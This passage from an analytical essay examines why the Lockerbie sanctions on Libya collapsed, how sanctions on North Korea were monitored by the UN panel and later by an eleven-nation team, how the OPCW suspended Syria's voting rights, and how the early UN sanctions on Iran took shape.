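### Why the coalition accepted a neutral trial

On 24 August 1998 the United States and Britain proposed that three Scottish judges try the suspects in the Netherlands, without a jury and under Scottish law. Both governments had rejected much the same plan in 1994. They now presented it as their own and cited the OAU's support.

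According to Hurd, Libya's legal arguments made it easier for sympathetic governments to break the sanctions, and the resulting defections made it damaging for the coalition to continue. If the Council kept demanding something that many members openly refused to do, it would look like an instrument of two governments and lose influence over later crises. Canada's UN ambassador warned in 1998 that the Council could not lead without a "followership". Kofi Annan, the secretary-general, feared that the sanctions would lose all legitimacy. Hurd thinks the coalition gave up its preferred trial to protect the Council.

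The dates support the second step only in part. Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic all sent flights in September, after the coalition had made its offer, so only the prospect of those flights could have influenced the offer. The rethinking also began before the Ouagadougou decision. Jentleson and Whytock cite the memoirs of Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, who discussed alternatives with her British counterpart over Christmas 1997 because the prospects for keeping the sanctions were fading. The African deadline may well have brought those discussions to a close. The Lockerbie Case's *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015) goes further, saying that the OAU's decision, along with similar decisions by other organisations, finally induced the two governments to agree. Robert Black, the Scottish law professor who wrote it, had drawn up his own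 plan for a neutral trial, so he is well informed but not disinterested.

Support had weakened outside Africa too. In 1996 the US Congress authorized penalties on European firms that did business with Libya, which angered governments whose help the United States needed. Russia called for a compromise in September 1997, and two Italian planes broke the flight ban in April 1998. On Voeten's theory, smaller states infer from a major power's public shift, like Russia's, that defiance has become safer.

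Some scholars think sanctions weaken over time on their own, as attention fades and the coalition becomes harder to hold together. Hurd agrees that this coalition was becoming harder to hold together but argues that Libya's campaign was the cause. It is hard to test what African governments would have done without the campaign. The sanctions on Iraq also eroded with time, but Libya could point to a specific offer that the coalition kept refusing, which made it easier for outsiders to blame the coalition for the deadlock.

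In a resolution of 27 August, the Council promised to suspend the sanctions once the suspects reached the Netherlands for trial. It never made Iraq such a clear promise. Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's leader, still hesitated for seven months because he feared that the trial would be used to overthrow him. He gave way after Annan and South Africa's president, Nelson Mandela, passed on assurances that investigators would question the men only about the bombing and that the trial would not be used to undermine his government. The suspects arrived on 5 April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions. In January 2001 the judges convicted one man and acquitted the other. Libya accepted responsibility for its officials' actions in August 2003 and agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion. The Council formally lifted the sanctions the following month, with the United States and France abstaining.

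### Whether Libya bought its support

Libya paid for some goodwill. Gambia sent a plane to Libya in September 1998, reportedly to thank it for paying Gambia's overdue UN contributions. Libya reportedly also paid Malawi's arrears in 1999, and Malawi then criticised American and British "intransigence".

These payments complicate the first step of Hurd's argument. He takes the defectors' eagerness for publicity as a sign that they thought they could justify their actions. But a president who owed Libya a favour would also want his visit on television. The Mail & Guardian reported that Qaddafi praised Mugabe for his "courage" in flying to Tripoli, and Mugabe might have valued the praise whatever he thought of the Montreal Convention.

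Libyan money probably influenced which presidents flew to Tripoli more than it influenced what the OAU demanded. Africa's three Security Council members abstained in March 1992, before the sanctions began, and the OAU was asking for relief a year later. Libya's oil income ranged from $7 billion to almost $11 billion a year for most of the 1990s but fell below $6 billion in 1998, so African defiance peaked when Libya had least to spend, although paying a small country's UN dues costs little. Mandela backed the compromise for reasons of his own, including gratitude for Libya's help against apartheid. The OAU also complained of economic losses to other African peoples, which is a material interest but not a bribe.

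### Whether the sanctions succeeded

By 2003 the coalition had obtained a trial, compensation, an acceptance of responsibility and a sharp fall in Libyan support for terrorism. Jentleson and Whytock therefore treat the UN sanctions as part of a successful policy of coercion, though they call the results up to 1998 mixed. They think the policy worked better once the United States sought to change Libya's conduct rather than its government, and once UN authorisation gave the sanctions more legitimacy and economic weight.

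They also describe strong domestic pressure on Qaddafi. Libya's economy shrank by 30% in 1993, and inflation reached 50% in 1994. Officers attempted a coup, and fighting with Islamist groups killed about 600 people between 1995 and 1998. In 1998 Qaddafi sided with officials who wanted foreign investment. The sanctions can't account for all of this, since low oil prices and Qaddafi's mismanagement also did great damage.

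Hurd replies that both sides made concessions. Libya delayed the trial for seven years, secured written limits on the investigation and gained prestige in Africa for holding out. His case looks even stronger if Libya first offered a neutral trial in March 1992, because the sanctions had not yet begun to hurt. Libya had proposed a Scottish court abroad by 1994, so the coalition conceded much more on the trial's location than Libya did.

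However, Libya's early offers may have been bluffs. The coalition never tested them, and Qaddafi's hesitation after August 1998 shows that he found it hard to hand over the men even on terms close to his own. The sanctions probably gave him a reason to do so and to pay compensation afterwards. The two accounts are compatible, because Jentleson and Whytock explain why Libya wanted a settlement and Hurd explains why the coalition had to offer one that African governments could accept.

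## North Korea since 2006: unanimous sanctions and a monitoring team outside the UN

The Security Council repeatedly tightened its sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, each time by a unanimous vote that included China and Russia, which border the country. In 2024 Russia shut down the panel of experts that investigated breaches. Eleven governments, all American allies or partners, then set up their own team to do the same work. The sanctions still bind every state. Outsiders now mostly have to decide whether to believe the team's reports, whereas in Iraq and Libya they turned against the penalty itself.

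### Hidden plutonium and a disputed exit

North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declarations until 1992. It declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over a few years, so it had probably hidden some plutonium. It refused to let them examine two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactors, but the deal collapsed in late 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

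On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. Article X requires three months' notice and an explanation of the events that threaten the departing state's supreme interests. North Korea said it had already served all but one day of the notice in 1993. Critics replied that it had to restart the notice period, and that a state can't cancel an earlier breach by withdrawing. The treaty's members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The chairmen of their meetings began holding North Korea's nameplate themselves so that nobody had to decide.

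North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. If its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was valid, the test did not break the treaty, although its earlier concealment did. Five days later, the Security Council ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and retract its withdrawal, so later tests violated that order regardless of what the treaty required.

North Korea complains, with some justification, of selective enforcement. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and the Council condemned them but imposed no sanctions. The usual reply is that neither country had signed the treaty, whereas North Korea had signed it and deceived the inspectors.

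### Why China and Russia voted for the sanctions

The main resolutions, all unanimous, were these:

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1718, October 2006 | First nuclear test | Banned trade in heavy weapons and nuclear and missile goods, and sales of luxury goods to North Korea |
| 1874, June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Banned all North Korean arms exports; created the panel of experts |
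| 2094, March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Restricted banking and transfers of cash |
| 2270, March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test | Required inspection of all cargo; limited coal and iron exports |
| 2321, November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Capped coal exports |
| 2371, August 2017 | Intercontinental missile tests | Banned exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375, September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Banned textile exports; capped sales of refined oil |
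| 2397, December 2017 | Another intercontinental missile test | Cut the oil cap to 500,000 barrels a year; ordered states to send North Korean workers home within two years |

Neither China nor Russia wanted a nuclear North Korea. Each test gave the United States a reason to put more missile defences in the region, and gave South Korea and Japan a reason to consider their own nuclear weapons. China and Russia are also two of the five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, a privilege that loses value as others acquire the bomb. In 2017 they had more urgent reasons to support sanctions, because President Trump was threatening war and Washington had begun to penalise Chinese firms that dealt with North Korea.

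China and Russia also obtained concessions. In September 2017 the United States dropped its demands for a complete oil embargo and a freeze on Kim Jong Un's assets. Russia could keep shipping its own coal through the North Korean port of Rajin. Resolution 2270 let countries keep buying North Korean coal if the money supported ordinary people's livelihoods, and China bought more of it in 2016 than in 2015. The states that softened the sanctions are therefore as open to the charge of self-interest as those that proposed them. On Voeten's account, these concessions don't weaken the authorisation because they are part of the bargain that reassures smaller states.

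The bargain held for a while. Chinese customs recorded an 88% fall in imports from North Korea in 2018. Some distant states also complied. Uganda announced in 2016 that it would end its military and police cooperation with North Korea, though it did so during a visit by South Korea's president, who was offering development aid.

### How the panel gathered evidence

The panel helped the Council committee that runs the sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel* reports that the secretary-general appointed the panel's eight experts, who analysed information about breaches, recommended improvements and proposed names for the sanctions list. In practice, the five permanent members, Japan and South Korea each had a national on the panel.

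The experts could not search premises or summon witnesses, so they relied on governments' intelligence, satellite images, shipping data and company records, and wrote to states and firms for explanations. In July 2013, for example, Panama stopped a North Korean ship, the *Chong Chon Gang*, and found Cuban fighter jets and missile parts under a cargo of sugar. The experts inspected the weapons, studied the ship's papers and considered Cuba's explanation that North Korea was only going to repair the weapons. They concluded that the shipment still broke the sanctions, and in 2014 the committee put the ship's operator on the sanctions list.

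The experts tried to agree on each report, which then went to the committee, the Council and usually the public. *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025), an analysis by 38 North, a website about North Korea, quotes the view that Russian and Chinese challenges to the panel's findings "made the final consensus more powerful". The panel was therefore like the body with an easy veto in the earlier example. A finding against a Chinese company carried weight because a Chinese expert had not blocked it, but the absence of such a finding meant little. China blocked publication of the 2011 report, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the experts to change a report that embarrassed it.

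HLS PILAC's *Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (2024), a primer from a Harvard Law School programme, lists other weaknesses of UN panels: uneven cooperation from governments, inconsistent working methods and a potential lack of due process. Cooperation with the North Korea panel was uneven. According to The Diplomat (2024), the panel's final report noted that 18 states had recorded trade with North Korea that seemed to include banned goods, but only five of them answered the panel's questions. Four said the data were wrong, and the fifth claimed a humanitarian exemption.

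### The vetoes of 2022 and 2024

In March 2022 North Korea tested an intercontinental missile for the first time since 2017. The Security Council had promised in Resolution 2397 to tighten limits on oil if this happened, and the United States proposed doing so. The draft had the support of 13 of the 15 members, but China and Russia vetoed it on 26 May, arguing that more sanctions would harm ordinary North Koreans without bringing disarmament.

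Russia soon had a stronger reason to object, because its war in Ukraine was using up shells and missiles, and North Korea had large stocks that the Council had forbidden it to export. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Only weeks earlier, the panel had said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between the two countries (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*).

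Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* summarises the debate. The American delegate pointed out that the Council had renewed the panel unanimously for 14 years. South Korea's delegate compared Russia's veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia's delegate replied that the panel had become a Western weapon that relied on newspaper headlines and poor photographs. He also complained that the sanctions burdened the population and had no end date. The embargo on Iraq had also lacked an end date, and had lost much of its support as a result.

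*DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes Russia's proposal for all the sanctions to expire every year unless the Council renewed them. Any permanent member could then have ended them with a single veto. China wanted the committee to endorse the panel's reports before the Council saw them. Most members opposed both ideas. The final draft offered a review of the sanctions by April 2025 and made the panel's mid-term report confidential.

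Russia's timing makes it hard to believe that its complaint about open-ended sanctions, though reasonable, was its main motive. China shared the complaint but did not veto the panel. In April, just before the panel closed, three of its experts reported that debris from a missile that landed in Kharkiv in January came from a North Korean weapon. Algeria, Ecuador, Guyana, Mozambique and Sierra Leone, none of them adversaries of Russia, had also voted to keep the panel.

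### The team of eleven

In October 2024, eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. It has no UN mandate and cannot add names to the UN sanctions list. Its first report, in May 2025, covered arms transfers to Russia and Russia's training of North Korean troops, according to the Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Koreans who use false identities to get computing jobs.

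The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published the third report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*, in September 2026. Its evidence comes from member governments and open sources. The team concedes that it can't independently verify everything it takes from the media, but it has "high confidence" in its conclusions. It notified 35 countries before publication and included the replies that contained new, substantive information. This gave governments a chance to correct errors, an important safeguard for a body with so many critics.

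The team estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Press reports mostly repeated the upper figure of about 100,000, but the lower figure is about a third of that, so the total is a rough estimate.

North Korea rejected the report and called the team's scrutiny unlawful interference, according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings* (2026). Earlier in the year, its UN mission had argued that the international community can't recognise a body set up outside the UN, as tportal reports in *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. In The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson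 defends the labour programme as an exercise of rights under treaties with other countries. This defence is weak because the Security Council's binding decisions override other treaties, as Libya found at the World Court in 1992.

38 North expected Russia and China to call the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team illegitimate and a tool of Western interests, as Russia had already said of the UN panel. Neither country seems to have changed its conduct much in response to the team's reports. The team found that about 10,000 new North Korean workers reached China in the year to January 2026, and that the Russian government uses student visas to disguise other North Korean workers, some of whom build military drones. China has restricted North Korean computing workers, but apparently for its own security. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes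 the reported arrest of one such worker for stealing Chinese military secrets.

### Whether outsiders believe the team

38 North predicted that neutral governments would mostly ignore the team, seeing its recommendations as a burden, taking little interest in North Korea's weapons and not wanting to seem to side with the West. It expected multinational companies to heed the team more, because they fear losing access to Western banks. A company can comply for that reason without believing the team has any right to judge it.

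Some governments have nevertheless acted on the team's evidence. Greig reports that Argentina froze assets and opened an investigation into a woman suspected of laundering the computing workers' pay. Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger of identity papers. Laos confirmed that 19 North Koreans named in the second report had entered the country and said that all had left by 2025. It also set up a national committee to investigate, but denied that several of the companies in the report existed. The detail of this reply suggests that Laos thought the team had some standing.

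The four governments' motives for responding are less clear. The United States imposed sanctions on firms and people in Laos and Vietnam in March 2026, after the team had named them, so Laos had reason to fear more penalties when it replied in July. The team also offers favourable publicity to governments that cooperate, and the team itself judged the four countries' responses, including Vietnam's, to be meaningful. Some outsiders may not realise that the team is separate from the UN. Greig calls its work a UN report, and tportal states in a headline that the UN created the team.

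Support from other European countries is also weak evidence. The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026) reports that ten countries outside the EU joined the EU's October decision to sanction three more people and four organisations. Serbia was among them, though it has long refused to join the EU's sanctions on Russia. Serbia gives up almost nothing by joining the sanctions on North Korea, and it helps its application for EU membership by doing so.

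Figures on the ban on North Korean workers abroad allow a rough comparison of compliance before and after the panel closed. Before the ban, American officials estimated that North Korea had nearly 100,000 workers abroad, who earned it more than $500 million a year. Russia told the sanctions committee that the number with valid Russian work permits fell from about 30,000 to 11,500 during 2018. The team estimates that 15,000 to 30,000 were working in Russia at the end of 2025. The permit figures exclude people working on other visas, so the true fall in 2018 was probably smaller, but Russia seems to have since reversed much of whatever reduction it made. These figures can't show how much the panel's closure contributed, because Russia was also drawing closer to North Korea at the time.

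The same estimates show that cooperation from countries other than China and Russia can achieve little. Subtracting the team's figures for those two from its totals leaves only about 600 to 1,300 workers in all other countries. Even if all the other governments believed the team and sent the workers home, North Korea would keep at least 98% of its overseas workers.

### The case for and against the team

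The team's best defence is that the Council has already authorised the rules it monitors. Russia and China voted for those rules and are still bound by them, and the state that closed the UN panel was itself suspected of breaking them. The team can also publish findings about Russian and Chinese firms that those two governments could have kept out of a UN report. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) on the Report* urges the Council to restore the panel with its old strength and structure. A coalition that wanted to control the evidence would have less reason to ask for this, although the team's members risk little by asking while Russia can veto the request.

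An outsider can object that every member of the team is an ally or partner of the United States, so their agreement is weak evidence. None of the five developing countries that voted to keep the panel in 2024 is a member. The governments that supply and assess the evidence also use it to impose their own penalties. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026) says that new American, Australian and EU sanctions that October built on the team's reports. The Council's authorisation doesn't resolve this objection, because a state can accept that the ban on North Korean workers is binding and still doubt that a particular factory employs them.

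Bias could also lead the team to say too little. 38 North warned that members might go easy on China to protect their trade, or that Washington might spare Russian firms for the sake of talks on Ukraine. The third report partly answers this concern, since it says that most of the workers are in China and accuses the Russian government of running the visa scheme. But outsiders can't see what the members left out, and the team has no Russian or Chinese expert to challenge its findings. Experts from countries such as Guyana or Mozambique could provide some of that scrutiny without giving Russia a veto.

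Governments may soon face the same choice over Iran, between relying on a coalition's evidence and having none. Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the UN's Iran panel in September 2026, and NDTV (2026) mentions a team like the one monitoring the North Korea sanctions as one possible replacement.

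## Syria and the Chemical Weapons Convention: punishment by vote of a treaty's members

In 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, as it did with the North Korea panel seven years later. Governments that wanted the investigation to continue turned to the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, none of which has a veto. In 2018 the members gave their own investigators the power to identify those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The United States, Britain and France also bombed Syria in 2018 over the same kind of breach, without international authorisation.

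### Penalties that members accept when they join

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the possession and use of chemical weapons. Its 193 members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague through a Conference, in which each has one vote, and an Executive Council of 41 members. Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, sets out the penalties. If a member misses a deadline set by the Council for correcting a breach, the Conference may suspend some of that member's rights. For breaches that could seriously damage the Convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures, such as limits on trade. It brings especially grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

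The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria*, an analysis on a specialist blog about chemical weapons, explains the voting rules. Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, the chair allows another 24 hours for talks, after which a decision of substance needs a two-thirds majority, not counting abstentions. Every member, including any later target, agreed to this procedure on joining, so the coalition does not have to invent a penalty after a violation. But only the Security Council can order an embargo. According to Syria Direct's *Global chemical weapons watchdog strips Syria of its voting rights*, a referral there was unlikely to achieve much because Russia and China could veto any sanctions.

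### What Syria declared in 2013

In August 2013 a suspected attack with the nerve agent sarin killed more than 1,000 people in Eastern Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Syria then averted Western air strikes by joining the Convention under American and Russian pressure, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) recounts. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. According to OPCW (2026), other members destroyed all the declared chemicals removed from Syria in 2014. OPCW inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared.

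The list was incomplete, and the attacks went on. The Trench counts more than 300 between 2014 and 2018, some with sarin and most with chlorine. Chlorine has many industrial uses, so countries may legally keep it, but using it as a weapon breaks the Convention. The Syrian government denied every attack and blamed insurgents. A Security Council resolution of September 2013 had promised penalties if Syria failed to comply, but when Western governments proposed some in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

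### Who may name the culprit

The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish that somebody had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to say who. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, gave that task to a Joint Investigative Mechanism staffed by the UN and the OPCW. The mechanism blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Islamic State for using mustard gas. In October 2017 it found Syria responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed the mechanism's renewal the following month.

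At a special session in June 2018, the Convention's members voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that the Convention makes the OPCW a technical body that establishes facts about chemicals and leaves the Security Council to assign blame. On this view, members could add a new function only by amending the treaty, which is much harder than winning a two-thirds vote.

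Supporters replied that the Convention requires the Conference to take the measures needed to ensure compliance, which it can hardly do without knowing who has failed to comply. They could also point to the Convention's annex on verification, which requires inspectors who investigate an alleged attack to report anything that might identify the origin of the weapons. The 2018 decision uses similar words, requiring staff to report all information "potentially relevant to the origin of those chemical weapons".

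The supporters have the better argument, though the annex covers evidence that inspectors come across and does not mention a permanent team of investigators. Russia's objection is also weaker because it had accepted in 2015 that OPCW staff could help assign blame, in a body whose renewal it could veto. Still, governments that had opposed the change might reasonably wonder what other powers a two-thirds majority could find in a treaty they had already signed.

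The new Investigation and Identification Team reported in April 2020 on three attacks around the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian aircraft had twice dropped sarin bombs and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of a hospital. That standard is lower than a criminal court would require. The Syrian government refused the team access to the country. OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) points out that the Security Council had ordered the government to cooperate.

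### The vote of April 2021

The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days from 9 July 2020 to declare the weapons and facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare any other chemical weapons it still had and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this. France then drafted a decision to suspend Syria's rights, with the support of 46 delegations, and the Conference adopted it on 21 April 2021, the first suspension in the OPCW's history. The finding, request and deadline that preceded the vote gave Syria the chance to comply that the Chayeses thought a coalition should offer before it punishes. Syria also could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood the Convention's ban on using sarin.

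The count was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. The Trench breaks it down by the OPCW's regional groups:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 11 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Asia | 16 | 9 | 16 | 15 |
| Eastern Europe | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 14 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Western Europe and others | 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 87 | 15 | 34 | 57 |

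The Trench concludes that a majority in every region supported the penalty. This is true only if abstentions are left out, as they are under the voting rules. In Africa, more members abstained than voted in favour, while the Western group was almost unanimous, with only the Holy See abstaining. Across all regions, the 87 supporters made up 45% of the treaty's members.

The abstentions nonetheless helped the coalition. If 29 of the 34 abstainers had voted against, the decision would have fallen short of two-thirds. Eight of them, including India, South Africa, Sudan and Vietnam, had opposed giving the OPCW the power to name culprits in 2018, so their abstentions suggest weaker opposition. Six others (Malawi, Mexico, Nigeria, Oman, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates) had voted for that power but abstained on the penalty. No government that voted for the power in 2018 voted against the penalty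 in 2021.

The abstainers who explained themselves mostly talked about procedure. India (2021) called any use of chemical weapons reprehensible but preferred to settle the matter through consultation. It also wanted investigations to be impartial and to follow the Convention's procedures scrupulously, which was probably a polite criticism of the investigation team, since India had voted against creating it. South Africa (2021) regretted that members had not done more to reach consensus on such a fundamental matter. Daily Maverick (2021) reported on the eve of the vote that the South African government felt unable to vote against, because that might look like condoning chemical weapons. Mexico's abstention is harder to explain as distrust of the investigators, because Torres Córdova (2021), in *Statement by Minister Mauricio Torres Córdova*, condemned chemical weapons absolutely and supported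 the OPCW's mechanisms.

Interests mattered too. The Emirates, which abstained, had reopened their embassy in Damascus in 2018. Iraq, Jordan and Lebanon also abstained, and all three border Syria. Most of the 15 opponents were unsurprising, including Syria itself, Iran, China, and Russia and its five treaty allies.

Russia complained to the Security Council that Western governments had violated the Convention's norms and abandoned its long practice of consensus, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. Consensus was the usual practice, but the Convention provides for votes when members cannot reach it, and requiring consensus would have let Syria block its own penalty. Russia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations later also made the self-interest charge, calling the OPCW "an obedient tool in the hands of a group of Western states". That charge does not easily explain the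 votes of Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador and Uruguay, which all abstained in 2018 but voted for the suspension in 2021. The Trench nevertheless warns that if such votes come to look like a contest between the West and the East, developing countries may stop taking sides, and the decisions will lose legitimacy.

### What the suspension cost, and how it ended

Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council, the right to stand for the Council, and the right to hold office in the organisation. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it still had to disarm. One vote among 193 carries little weight, and Reuters (2026) calls the penalty largely symbolic. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021), however, called it a historic step towards restoring the ban. None of the states that voted for the penalty gave up any trade, so the 87 votes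 are weak evidence of who would have joined an embargo.

There is no sign that the suspension made President Bashar al-Assad's government more cooperative. In November 2023 the Conference recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and with equipment that could help make weapons. It also urged the General Assembly and the Security Council to act (OPCW, 2023).

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 for reasons unrelated to Syria's suspended vote at the OPCW. Syria remained a member of the Convention, and its rights stayed suspended. The new government let inspectors visit suspected sites, interview former experts and read documents that Assad had withheld. By May 2026 inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Assad's government had declared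 weapons at 26 locations, and the OPCW suspected about 100 more. On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Qatar had drafted the decision, which had 66 co-sponsors according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

Syria had not met the original terms. The 2021 decision promised to restore its rights once the OPCW's director-general reported that it had completed every measure demanded in 2020. Fadel Abdulghany, head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, which documents abuses in the war, points out in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 issues the inspectors had raised were still open ten days before the vote. The previous November, in OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference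 had already allowed the Council to restore the rights after considering "any progress made", and added that the decision set no precedent.

A critic could call this selective enforcement, because the members relaxed the terms for a government that Western states wanted to help. The day before the vote, Washington had announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. But UNIDIR's *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a study by the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the purpose of such penalties as re-establishing compliance as soon as possible. The new government was doing what Assad had refused to do, and insisting that it resolve the last of the 26 issues first might have given it less reason to continue. Sanctions on Iraq lost support in the 1990s when the United States demanded more than disarmament.

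### The air strikes of April 2018

On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors were just arriving to investigate, and the organisation's investigators did not blame the Syrian air force until January 2023.

The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the strikes had neither basis. They also could not be countermeasures, which may not involve force. Only Britain published a full argument under international law. It claimed that a state may use force without the Council's authorisation to relieve extreme humanitarian distress if the evidence of distress is convincing and generally accepted, no practicable alternative would save lives, and the force is necessary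 and proportionate. The American government's published legal opinion dealt with the president's powers under the US Constitution. France stressed Syria's breaches of the Convention and of Council resolutions.

Few governments have endorsed the British doctrine, and in 2000 the Group of 77 rejected any right of humanitarian intervention. Even on Britain's own terms, the evidence was hard to call generally accepted before the inspectors had looked at it. The repeated vetoes strengthened the claim that no alternative existed. The strikes may also have helped end the attacks, since The Trench's count of them ends in 2018. But by then the Syrian government had retaken most rebel territory around Damascus and had less use for chemical weapons.

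On the day of the strikes, Russia asked the Security Council to condemn them. Only China and Bolivia voted with it. Eight members voted against, including the three that had carried out the strikes, and four abstained. Outside the Council, Germany, which had taken no part, called the strikes necessary and appropriate. Turkey welcomed them, and Iran condemned them. An Arab League summit the next day called for an investigation into the use of chemical weapons and avoided condemning the strikes.

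If outsiders judged penalties mainly by procedure, some that objected to the strikes should have welcomed a penalty that followed the treaty. The roll call in OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Fifth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021) shows little of this. All eight states that had refused to condemn the strikes voted to suspend Syria three years later, while Russia, China and Bolivia, which had voted to condemn them, voted against suspension. Of the four abstainers, Peru supported the suspension, Kazakhstan opposed it, Ethiopia abstained again and Equatorial Guinea did not vote. Alignment with the coalition or with Russia predicts both sets of votes better than whether the penalty was authorised. However, fifteen governments are a small sample, and a government that thought the strikes unlawful might still have declined to support a resolution drafted by Russia, Syria's main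 ally.

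## Iran, 2006 to 2026: enforcers accused of breaking the deal themselves

In August 2020 the United States told the Security Council that Iran was violating its 2015 nuclear deal and that the UN sanctions lifted under the deal must return. Thirteen of the Council's other fourteen members refused to treat the notice as valid. In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany (the E3) sent a notice under the same provision, and the sanctions returned a month later. The United States had left the deal in 2018, whereas the E3 had stayed in it. But Russia and China say that the E3 broke the deal too and so lost the right to enforce it, and they treat the restored sanctions as void.

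### From secret enrichment to the 2015 deal

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed a secret uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment can produce reactor fuel or, taken further, material for a bomb. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sign safeguards agreements that let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. IAEA inspectors found that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years.

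The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors knew most of this by November 2003. Its statute requires it to report a formal finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, but it put off making one because Iran had just agreed with the E3 to suspend enrichment. The Board made the finding on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, a few weeks after Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. In February 2006 it reported Iran to the Council, by 27 votes to 3 with 5 abstentions. Russia and China abstained in the 2005 vote and voted in favour in 2006.

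The delay gave Iran a chance to correct its violations, as the Chayeses would have wanted, but it also gave Iran a fair complaint. The plant Iran restarted was under inspection and lawful in itself, so the finding seemed to punish Iran for ending a voluntary suspension rather than for its earlier concealment.

The Council then adopted six resolutions:

| Resolution | Votes for and against | Main effect |
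|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1 (Qatar against) | Ordered Iran to suspend enrichment |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0 | Banned sales of many nuclear and missile goods to Iran; froze some assets |
| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0 | Banned Iranian arms exports |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0 (Indonesia abstained) | Widened the financial, travel and trade restrictions |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0 | Repeated the demands without new sanctions |
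| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2 (Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstained) | Banned sales of heavy weapons to Iran; created a panel of experts |

Brazil and Turkey voted against the last resolution because, three weeks earlier, they had persuaded Iran to send 1,200 kilograms of enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States considered the offer inadequate because Iran's stockpile had grown and Iran planned to keep enriching.

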